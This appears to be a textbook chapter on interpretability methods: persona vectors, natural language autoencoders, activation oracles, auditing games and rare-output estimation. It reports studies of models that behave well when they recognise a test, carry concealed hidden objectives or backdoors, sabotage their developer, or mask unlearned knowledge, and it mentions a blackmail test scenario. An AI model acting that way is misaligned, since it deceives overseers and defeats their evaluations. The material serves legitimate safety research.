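Researchers use the Jacobian lens to look for single concepts that a model could put into words. Traits such as flattery or malice are broader, because they can affect a model's answers on almost any subject. Researchers can study these traits top-down by choosing one, looking for a pattern of activations that goes with it, and using that pattern to measure or change the trait without first tracing a circuit.

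### Subtracting averages

The usual method starts with two sets of prompts that differ in the trait. For flattery, one set might instruct the model to praise whatever the user writes, and the other to criticise it honestly. Researchers record the activations at one layer, average them within each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a contrast direction:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{with trait}} - \bar h_{\text{without trait}}.$$

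Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Two flattering answers have activations (4, 6) and (6, 6), which average (5, 6). Two critical answers have activations (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average (2, 2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction $v = (3, 4)$, which has length 5.

To measure flattery in a new answer with activations (4, 5), researchers calculate how far those activations point along $v$:

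$$\frac{(4,5)\cdot(3,4)}{5} = \frac{12+20}{5} = 6.4.$$

The average flattering answer scores 7.8 and the average critical one 2.8, so the new answer is closer to the flattering ones. To make the model less flattering, researchers subtract a multiple of $v$. Subtracting half of $v$ changes (4, 5) to (2.5, 3), which scores 3.9.

The subtraction cancels what the two sets have in common but keeps every difference between them, including irrelevant ones. If the flattering answers were also longer and the second number tracked length, this direction would measure length more than flattery. The method also produces a direction for almost any two sets of prompts, because their averages nearly always differ. Olah's warning about top-down searches therefore applies here too, and a direction needs testing on new prompts before its label can be trusted.

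### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues automated this method for character traits and called the resulting directions persona vectors. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a researcher only has to supply a description of the trait in ordinary language. Chen and colleagues focused on evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination. They chose these traits because they were worrying in a chatbot, not because of evidence from inside the models.

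The vectors were most useful for predicting the effects of fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Fine-tuning can change a model's character in unintended ways. In one case, researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Chen and colleagues found that such changes correlated strongly with how far fine-tuning had moved a model's activations along the relevant persona vector.

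*Where is the Mind?* (2026) suggests why. Fine-tuning changes weights, but its effect can be close to adding the same vector $b$ to the residual stream on every input. If $b = \alpha v$, where $v$ is the vector for evil, then fine-tuning does what steering does. Moving the whole model along an existing direction may also be easier for training than building a new behaviour that applies only to code. This is still a hypothesis. The correlation helps predict which fine-tuned models will be more malicious overall, but not what any of them will do with a particular prompt.

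The vectors also seem to measure how strong a trait is. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used a language model to write system prompts at five levels of each trait, and the scores rose roughly in line with the level. This was a fairly easy test, because the prompts were written to express the trait.

Vectors for different traits don't always work independently. The textbook describes a study that extracted ten vectors, two for each of psychology's "Big Five" personality dimensions, and could combine them by addition. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports more mixed results in two open models. Traits that training had already made the default stayed stable when researchers combined them with others, but some pairs of steerable traits interfered with each other. For certain traits the standard procedure found no usable direction, but the researchers recovered one by transferring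 a vector from a related fine-tuned model, so a failed search doesn't prove that a trait is absent.

Some of these traits may be organised around the role that models learn to play. In several open models, Anthropic found a direction, the "Assistant Axis", that tracks how closely the model resembles a helpful professional rather than some other character.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes persona vectors as a summary of the representation, not a complete account of the mechanism. That seems right, because a persona vector doesn't show which parts of the prompt led to the trait, which components wrote it into the activations, or how later layers turn it into words. The same study warns that stronger steering makes the trait stronger but the text worse.

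### The 0% score of Claude Sonnet 4.5

A direction can answer an important question even without that detail. In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in scenarios that gave it opportunities to misbehave, and the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. But the model recognised the scenarios as tests. If it behaved well for that reason, it might behave differently in ordinary use, so the score alone was not enough evidence that it would behave well there.

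The researchers had a direction for evaluation awareness, the model's internal recognition that it is in a test. When they subtracted this direction from the activations and reran the scenarios, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

The experiment showed that the perfect score depended at least partly on something this direction encodes, which the outputs alone could not have shown. But 8% is not necessarily the rate in ordinary use, because the direction might also encode a general sense that a story is contrived, or some caution that the model would have in real situations too. Subtracting it can also produce activations that the model never normally has. The result doesn't explain how the model recognises a test or why this improves its behaviour. A rough answer was enough for Anthropic to decide whether to trust the score, which is why researchers at Google DeepMind have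 used such cases in a wider argument about what interpretability should aim for.

A strong enough push in any direction can change what a model does, so steering results need a comparison with random directions. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt sets off) in 16 models. They steered along a direction built from six questions that Anthropic had earlier used to detect such models, but this worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but someone checking an unfamiliar model wouldn't know the trigger. A direction that is good for detecting a state can therefore be no better than a random one for controlling it, much as a probe can read information that the model doesn't use.

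### Turning an activation into text and back

A contrast direction can only answer a question that someone thought to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a way to describe activations without choosing the subject in advance. It uses two networks that start as copies of the model under study:

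1. The verbaliser receives one activation from a middle or late layer in place of a word in its prompt. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads only this description and tries to rebuild the original activation.

If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $R$ the reconstructor, training reduces the average of

$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2.$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training favours those that led to the closest reconstructions. For example, if the activation is (0.6, 0.8), a description that leads the reconstructor to produce (0.8, 0.6) has a squared error of 0.08, and one that leads it to produce (0, 1) has a squared error of 0.40, so training makes the first description more likely.

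This objective doesn't require the description to be readable, so the two networks could develop a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, the team first trained both networks on summaries of ordinary text written by Claude Opus 4.5. They also penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far during reinforcement learning. To check for hidden codes, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

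The team acknowledges, however, that the initial training introduces unknown biases. They asked Opus 4.5 to say what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of each passage, so the verbaliser began by imitating Opus's guesses about a model's internal processing.

They measured success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if it reconstructs every activation perfectly. The score was 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training, so the descriptions still miss a fair amount of what is in the activations.

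### What Anthropic found with the descriptions

The best evidence for the method comes from cases where researchers could check a description against other evidence. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian after the user mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. Because the pattern was so persistent, they suspected faulty training data, and they then found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

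Researchers can also steer the model by editing a description, passing the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and adding the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. When they changed the planned rhyme in the description from *rabbit* to *mouse*, the model changed its rhyme about half the time.

A second experiment is more informative because the edit did not contain the new answer. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that this behaviour was brittle and did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

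They also used the method to look for evaluation awareness that the model doesn't express. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer is about to replace it and that he is having an affair, which makes blackmail possible. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and wrote nothing about being tested, but a description of its activations included the phrase "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

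To measure this more widely, the team took 50 random positions from each of the model's responses and counted a transcript as showing test awareness if the description at any position referred to a test. Among transcripts of Anthropic staff using the model for coding, two (4%) met this standard, and both were conversations about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

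Nobody can check directly whether the model had recognised a test, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect recognition. Adding an evaluation-awareness direction raised the measured rate of awareness, and subtracting it lowered the rate. Rewriting prompts to sound more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations they tried. The measure therefore changed as expected, but its absolute values mean little. On the blackmail test, it detected awareness less often than reading the model's response did, partly because 50 positions are a small sample of a very long response.

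### Invented details

Natural language autoencoders often produce descriptions with false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. The rate of such errors stayed about the same throughout training, even though true statements helped the reconstructor more than false ones.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes in the descriptions are more often right than names or quotations, and that statements that recur at several neighbouring positions are more often right than those that appear once. They therefore read the descriptions for themes and use them mainly to suggest hypotheses.

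But they could test these rules only on statements about the input text, which anyone can read. The method is valuable for its statements about what the model has inferred or intends, and there is no text to check those against. The verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it could also add inferences that the activation doesn't contain. A sparse autoencoder or a linear probe is much less able to do that.

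It is also impractical to describe the activation at every position in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, because each description takes about 500 tokens.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles to answer questions with known answers and to predict the text around an activation. In one test, they fine-tuned a model to play Taboo, where it had to help the user guess the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle could name both the goal of the game and the secret word from the model's activations. It had not been trained for this kind of task, and more varied training data consistently improved generalisation to new tasks.

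*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from that text, as any reader could. A correct answer would then reveal nothing about how the model processed the text. The paper also found problems with the usual training data and made some progress by using better conversations and activations from several layers, but it predicts that the largest gains will come from a better training task.

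The question can also bias the oracle's answer. If researchers ask whether a model represents its user as Russian, the oracle can guess "yes" from the question, whereas a natural language autoencoder gets no such hint. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built their own oracles and found that rewording a question could change scores by 10% in either direction. When asked about an answer on electronic locks, one of these oracles invented an explanation about memorable brand names. But an oracle lets researchers ask about the exact property they care about, which a general description may not mention.

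### Training an interpreter end to end

Jacob Steinhardt's *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes a more ambitious version. Researchers would choose a task that an AI assistant could do well only by learning something important about another model's internal structure, such as predicting what an intervention will do or finding which neurons to ablate to turn a behaviour off. They would then train the assistant on as much data for this task as possible and find a way to put what it has learned into a form people can use.

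His example is the Predictive Concept Decoder. An encoder compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a separate decoder predicts the model's behaviour from this list alone. It first trains on web text and then learns to answer users' questions. Because the decoder never receives the activations, its answers have to depend on concepts that people can inspect.

The proposal is attractive because researchers can measure how wrong predictions about interventions are, so a fluent but false explanation would score badly. But the complete understanding that Steinhardt hopes for would be in the assistant's parameters, and people would get only what passes through the list of concepts. As with the Alignment Research Center's estimators, the method could succeed without anyone understanding the model as a whole.

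*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current tools help AI agents predict if a change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Agents with an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder did no better than agents that only read the transcript. The tools' outputs usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. Training models on the measured outcomes of such experiments helped them predict their own reactions to new kinds of prompt. This supports Steinhardt's choice of training data, although better predictions don't prove that the models drew on knowledge of their own internals.

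### The first auditing game

In an auditing game, one group plants a secret in a model and another group tries to find it. Because the first group knows the secret, the game can test methods that are otherwise hard to check. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game with four teams of researchers who did not know what they were looking for.

The model's training data included invented documents about a University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by reward models, the networks that score answers during training. Some were harmless, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as lower scores for advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and hide that it was doing so. Its secret objective was to get high scores from reward models, even where their scoring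 was wrong.

The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Searching the training data was itself a powerful method, so the game showed that access helped, but not how much of the benefit came from reading activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues separated the two in a later version that used AI agents as auditors. Agents that could only talk to the model and read natural language autoencoder descriptions found the objective without any training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found this described as a known bias of reward models. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general data did not reliably help, because it had features for individual preferences but none for the idea that connected them.

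The autoencoder helped agents that had the full training data. When agents had only the part containing the invented documents, a plain search found those documents almost immediately and the autoencoder's descriptions added nothing. The choice of layer also mattered, since descriptions from a later layer did not mention reward models. The verbaliser began as a copy of the model with the secret, so some of what it wrote could have come from what it had already learned from the documents rather than from the activation it was given.

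### Comparisons with black-box methods

A test with only one planted secret may happen to favour a particular tool. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI agent investigated each model with various tools and could submit up to ten guesses.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent found the behaviour about 37% of the time. The best tools were black-box tools, which use only inputs and outputs, and they raised this to more than 50%. One of them had the model write messages as many kinds of user. A model that flattered only Anthropic researchers wrote messages such as "I'm working at Anthropic on AI safety", and the agent could see that it answered them with unusual enthusiasm.

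Tools that read a model's internals had mixed results. Activation oracles worked best, outperforming plain conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours in one group of models. For a model that quietly argued against AI regulation, success rose from 0% to 88%. Sparse autoencoders helped less, and internal tools as a whole were most useful on the easier models.

Part of the problem was how the agents used the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each tool separately and found that some reliably produced evidence that the agents failed to turn into a correct guess. The agents stopped using a good tool too early, followed false leads, or saw the right behaviour without recognising it as the secret. The success rates therefore depend on both the tool and the investigator, and a better investigator might make better use of the internal evidence.

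A better investigator would also raise the black-box baseline. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to audit models through conversation. They first rewarded alarming findings, and the auditor learned to manufacture them. They then had a judge compare pairs of investigations and included models with no hidden behaviour, and Haiku learned to run controlled experiments. It matched the much larger Opus 4.6, and its skill carried over to AuditBench models.

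The success of an audit also depends on how well the model hides its behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an AI auditor identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behaviour, so this task was much easier than AuditBench.

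Black-box methods have the advantage in most of these comparisons, but they depend on evidence in the model's text. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If that trend continues, auditors will have less text to examine.

Examining a model through its neurons may take fewer resources than other methods. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which let them search the weights for a planted behaviour without guessing which prompt would trigger it. They tried this on models with backdoors and on models that had become broadly malicious after narrow training. The comparison requires the original model, which a developer has but an outside auditor may not. Neurons chosen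 by their descriptions generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Shone and Dunlap also examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. These models give fewer correct answers on a test of that knowledge, so a black-box test would suggest the training had worked. Judging by the neurons, most of the methods had hidden the knowledge without removing it.

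## Do internal explanations predict behaviour on new inputs?

Shone and Dunlap concluded that training had mostly hidden dangerous knowledge without removing it. This implies that the models should give the correct answers again under some other prompt, or after a little more training. Such predictions are a hard test of an explanation because researchers can't adjust the explanation to fit a result they haven't seen.

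An explanation that fits every case it was built from may only summarise those cases. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from machine translation, where a model might respond to gender directly or use a person's profession as a proxy. Repeating the analysis supports both explanations. They predict different behaviour only when a person's gender differs from the one associated with their profession, as in a sentence about a male nurse, so researchers need such sentences to tell which explanation is right.

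Internal evidence also has to predict behaviour better than simpler methods do, such as using the model's confidence in its answer or having another model predict the behaviour from the same prompt.

### Predicting which answers are right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, asked whether knowing how a model solves a familiar task helps to predict when it will get an unfamiliar version right. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on five tasks:

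- **IOI:** complete a sentence with the indirect object, as in the GPT-2 circuit.
- **PriceTag:** decide whether a price lies between two bounds.
- **RAVEL:** recall facts.
- **MMLU:** answer multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.
- **UnlearnHP:** follow an instruction to act as if it had forgotten Harry Potter.

They then changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't affect how to solve the task, such as adding typos, switching languages or rephrasing the question. They selected changes that lowered the model's accuracy. For example, rephrasing the IOI sentences reduced accuracy from 98% to 71%.

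Both their methods start from a causal abstraction of how the model solves the familiar prompts. For IOI, this abstraction computes whether the answer is the first or the second name. The researchers train directions in the residual stream to carry this value, so that swapping activations along those directions changes the answer as the abstraction predicts.

Counterfactual simulation checks whether the model has computed the value properly on a new prompt. Suppose the model answers an unfamiliar sentence with the first name. If it used its usual procedure, the activations along those directions should encode the value "first". The researchers insert these activations into a familiar prompt, such as *When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to*. The model would normally answer *Mary*, but if the inserted activations encode "first", it should answer *John*. The researchers repeat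 this with many familiar prompts, and the more often the answer changes as expected, the more likely they consider the original answer to be right.

Value probing takes less work. The researchers train a classifier on familiar prompts to read the value from the same activations, then use its certainty on a new prompt to judge whether the model's answer is right. If the classifier gives "first" a probability of 97%, the activations look like those from a familiar case and the answer is probably right, whereas a probability of 55% makes the answer more doubtful.

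Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's confidence, the probability it gave its own output, and with ordinary probes trained on examples of right and wrong answers. They scored each method by AUC-ROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

On familiar prompts, understanding the mechanism gave little advantage. Counterfactual simulation scored between 0.79 and 0.999 on the five tasks, and value probing between 0.60 and 0.89. An ordinary probe on the last token of the prompt scored between 0.80 and 0.96, and beat counterfactual simulation on three tasks. The differences were larger on changed prompts:

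| Task and change | Confidence (best version) | Ordinary probe, last token | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, new currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| IOI, another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, different examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| MMLU, distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| UnlearnHP, rephrased | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

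Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes tested, and on average it improved on earlier methods by about 14%. Its lead over confidence was small on MMLU and the rephrased UnlearnHP prompts, where researchers know only part of the mechanism. For MMLU, the abstraction covers little more than the multiple-choice format.

The clearest evidence that causal features matter comes from Huang and colleagues, who trained the same kind of probe on two sets of activations. It averaged 0.78 over the ten changes when trained on the activations that carry the causal variable, and 0.68 when trained on the rest of the activations, chosen without regard to cause. However, some early-layer representations strongly affected the answer but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly.

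Confidence was also less dependable than the table suggests, because researchers wouldn't know in advance which version to use. On UnlearnHP, confidence in the answer tokens scored 0.93 when the prompts were longer but 0.49 when they were rephrased. Counterfactual simulation has a similar problem. It scored 0.86 on the currency change only with a rule for picking the answer out of the model's text. A version that just compared the first few tokens scored 0.62, no better than confidence.

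These results are good evidence that a known mechanism can help identify unreliable answers. They don't show that researchers can predict what the model will say, since counterfactual simulation needs the model's answer and then many additional runs. Counterfactual simulation also assumes that a correct answer comes from the usual procedure. Othello-GPT seemed to have two ways of finding legal moves, and a check for only one of them could reject correct answers. The comparison left out a behavioural test, which is to translate the prompt back into its familiar form and see whether the model gives the same answer. This test is possible because the changes to the prompt don't alter the task.

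### Autoencoder features on new data

Sparse autoencoders seemed to offer a way to find robust features without first working out a mechanism. If an autoencoder had a feature for the property a probe was meant to detect, a probe built on that feature might ignore accidental correlations and keep working on new data.

In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues and a Google DeepMind team led by Lewis Smith found that probes trained on sparse autoencoder features mostly did not generalise better than probes trained on the ordinary activations. The DeepMind team gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. These results count against the idea that a feature with a sensible label is more robust than a direction fitted to examples, but they don't rule out other uses of sparse autoencoders, such as suggesting hypotheses.

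### Forecasting which rule a model learned

Researchers can also predict how a whole model will generalise. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Every string in the training data either had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, or met neither condition. A model could therefore classify every training string correctly by counting the parentheses or by checking the nesting.

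The string `())(` distinguishes the two rules. A counting model accepts it because it has two of each parenthesis, but a nesting model rejects it because after three symbols it has more closing parentheses than opening ones. Li and colleagues call such a position a violation. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training, but on strings like this one, some counted, some checked the nesting, and a few used only the first symbol.

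The researchers used attention from the end of familiar strings to predict which rule a model would apply to new ones. Some heads consistently gave different amounts of attention to violations and to other positions. Models with at least one such head usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. The models' answers on familiar strings couldn't have revealed this, because both rules gave the same answers there. The attention patterns also improved predictions based on the models' training settings, such as the number of layers.

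To test whether these heads carry out the nesting check, the researchers made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. In models whose heads always attended to violations, accuracy on the nesting rule fell, as expected. But most of the models with these heads had a different type, which attended to violations only when the string also ended on one. In models where this type was active on the new strings, the ablation improved accuracy. The presence of these heads therefore predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule, even though the heads lowered its accuracy on that rule. Ablating single heads gave the same pattern.

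Li and colleagues suggest that the heads may be a side effect of learning to nest, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They compare their approach with genetics, where red hair can predict a person's response to painkillers without causing it. In a second experiment, 79 models learned to turn statements into questions, for example changing *My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait* into *Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?* Heads that attended to the main verb's *does* predicted which models had learned the grammatical rule and which moved the first auxiliary verb, but ablating those heads made almost no difference.

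This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' finding that causal features were the most reliable, because they were judging individual answers from one model, while Li and colleagues were sorting many models by the rule they had learned. A side effect can be a good sign of which rule a model has, but researchers need enough similar models to establish the correlation, and nobody has hundreds of comparable frontier models with known behaviour.

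The ablations lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and their effects on these strings correlated only weakly with their effects on new strings. A circuit test that uses only familiar prompts can therefore miss components that matter on other inputs.

A behavioural test would have been easier here, since running a few strings like `())(` reveals the rule directly. A forecast from the model's internals would be more valuable where nobody knows which inputs to try.

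### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) proposed a competition to test this kind of prediction on much stronger models. Each case consists of an olympiad mathematics problem, a model that solves it, and a way of changing the problem. Competitors predict whether the model will still answer most of the changed versions correctly.

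Mathematicians wrote a template for each problem so that the organisers can generate as many versions as they need. In one geometry problem, the template varies the side lengths of a triangle and recalculates the answer. The organisers planned to use 180 problems, half of them previously unpublished, and at least eight models, which would give about 1,200 cases for training and 240 for testing. The test problems are private. A separate track covers models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, for methods that take a lot of compute to train.

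The organisers tried two simple methods on one 8-billion-parameter model. A probe on the last token of the problem was right about 58% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty while it reasoned was right about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The results varied a lot between test samples, so the difference is uncertain, but the uncertainty classifier did at least as well as the probe.

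Štefánik and colleagues let competitors use the models' behaviour as well as their activations. That is sensible for choosing a reliable model, but a winning entry would show that internal evidence helped only if it beat the best entry that used none.

Karvonen and colleagues found that tools for reading activations did not help agents predict the effect of editing a prompt. Some readings did help. In one case, a natural language autoencoder produced the description "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which correctly suggested that misleading parameter names had caused a model's coding error. But other descriptions left out the relevant information or misled the agent, which cancelled the gains.

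Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of these behaviours were simple, and that anyone with access to the model could have run the edited prompt. Anthropic mostly uses the tools where this check isn't possible, for example to judge whether a model believed that bypassing a permission was legitimate. Finding that belief is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permission without it, which is again a prediction about a changed situation. They therefore treat causal claims based on these tools as suggestive.

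### Outputs too rare to sample

Running the model is not a practical way to measure how often it produces an extremely rare output. If a model produces an output on one input in a billion, there is a less than 0.01% chance that 65,536 random inputs will include one that triggers it. The estimate will almost certainly be zero, as it would be for an output a billion times rarer. Yet a service that receives a billion inputs a day from the same distribution would produce the output about once a day, and a change in the inputs could make it much more common.

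*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested ways to estimate the probability that a transformer gives a particular, rarely chosen token the highest score. The transformers had one, two or four layers, and the inputs were random sequences of tokens, for example from Python code or Spanish text. Wu and Hilton chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they measured by running about 4 billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only the equivalent of 65,536 runs.

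One approach, importance sampling, makes the event more common and then corrects for having done so. If $p$ is the original distribution of inputs and $q$ the altered one,

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[\text{event}] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{event}]\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\text{event}]$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Suppose the event needs two particular tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, so that its probability is 1 in 100 million. If researchers raise the probability of each token to ½, the event happens in a quarter of the samples. Each occurrence then counts as only $10^{-8}/0.25 = 4 \times 10^{-8}$, and the average is again $10^{-8}$. Wu and Hilton used gradients to find which tokens to make more common. One version treated each position separately, and another took account of how tokens interact.

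The other approach extrapolates from activations and doesn't need to find an input that causes the event. Wu and Hilton's best method of this kind splits each final activation into a part $a$ along a direction that favours the target token and a remainder $b$. It then combines every $a$ with every $b$:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\#\{(i,j) : a_i + b_j \text{ produces the target token}\}.$$

Pairing every sampled $a$ with every sampled $b$ gives over 4 billion combinations from 65,536 samples. If the event requires an unusual $a$ and an unusual $b$, each occurring once in 10,000 inputs, the samples will contain about six or seven of each but probably no input with both. The pairings still give an estimate of about 1 in 100 million, if $a$ and $b$ are independent.

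Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling did best. Its position-by-position version was better on the smaller models, and the version with interactions on the larger ones. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton says this puts black-box methods in the lead, although importance sampling is not clearly black-box because it uses gradients. The activation method uses only the last layer, so it relies on very little understanding of how the model works.

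### A different ranking without the correction

Importance sampling often failed to find a triggering input for the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton's error measure isn't defined at zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates before scoring, using a formula fitted to known probabilities that nobody would have in practice. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same models and inputs but designed a measure that doesn't need this correction.

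They also introduced an activation method that approaches the rare event in stages. It starts with ordinary activations and keeps those closest to producing the target token. It then makes varied copies of these and raises the threshold for keeping them. If one in ten activations passes at each of eight stages, the overall probability is $0.1^8$, or 1 in 100 million. The copies come from a simplified distribution fitted to the model's activations, so the estimates can be wrong where that distribution is inaccurate.

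When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the older activation method on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older method did better because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating might be preferable for a catastrophic failure, where a false alarm does less harm than a miss. Importance sampling's lead in the original comparison therefore depended partly on the scoring.

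### Behavioural forecasts in larger models

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the behaviour of two commercial Claude models and their base models without looking at activations. For each query, they measured the probability of a harmful output, even if the model usually refused. They then used the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest in a much larger set of queries.

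Their method assumes that $-\log(-\log p)$ rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, where $p$ is the highest probability of success among those queries. For example, if the most dangerous of 100 queries has a 1 in 100 million chance of success and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the method predicts a 1 in 100 chance for the most dangerous of 10,000. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

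Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, steered a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then reweighted the answers to estimate how often the original model would give harmful ones. On several open models, the estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The steering direction is useful even if nobody can explain how it works. The researchers note that prompting or fine-tuning could also make harmful answers more common.

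Neither method can be expected to find a behaviour whose trigger is missing from the test queries. Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries the model receives in deployment. Angell and colleagues estimate the risk for a given query, and found that even harmless rewording could change that risk by several orders of magnitude.

Internal evidence might have its greatest advantage in predicting behaviour on new inputs. *Low probability estimation* gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to write news articles convincing enough to fool it. But suppose three neurons each respond to a different detail, and the model misbehaves only when all three are active. Researchers could discover this from the weights and estimate the probability that all three are active together,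 without finding an input that activates them all.

No method has yet done this in a realistic language model. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tested the Alignment Research Center's layer-by-layer estimates for networks with random weights. The estimates are part of the center's work on the matching sampling principle. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the estimates were sometimes more than 100 times as efficient as sampling, and their advantage for rare events grew as the events became less likely. But these networks had not been trained, so they contained no hidden trigger of this kind.

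## What stands between explaining parts and explaining the whole?

Good explanations of a model's parts don't automatically combine into a good explanation of the model. If a model misbehaves only when three particular neurons are active together, a researcher could describe each neuron correctly and still miss the danger. This problem has several causes, and researchers disagree about whether to keep working on them or settle for partial explanations that are useful in practice.

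### Small errors in many places

Suppose an explanation splits a computation into 50 stages and gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the result, the chance that the whole explanation is right is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61.$$

Getting the result right 90% of the time would take about 99.8% accuracy at every stage.

However, networks often still work after losing some of their parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott, who argue against the bottom-up approach in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), note that models often behave much the same even after researchers remove entire layers. Goodfire's 67-million-parameter model also still worked, with a moderately higher loss, when researchers kept only the relevant pieces of its weight matrices.

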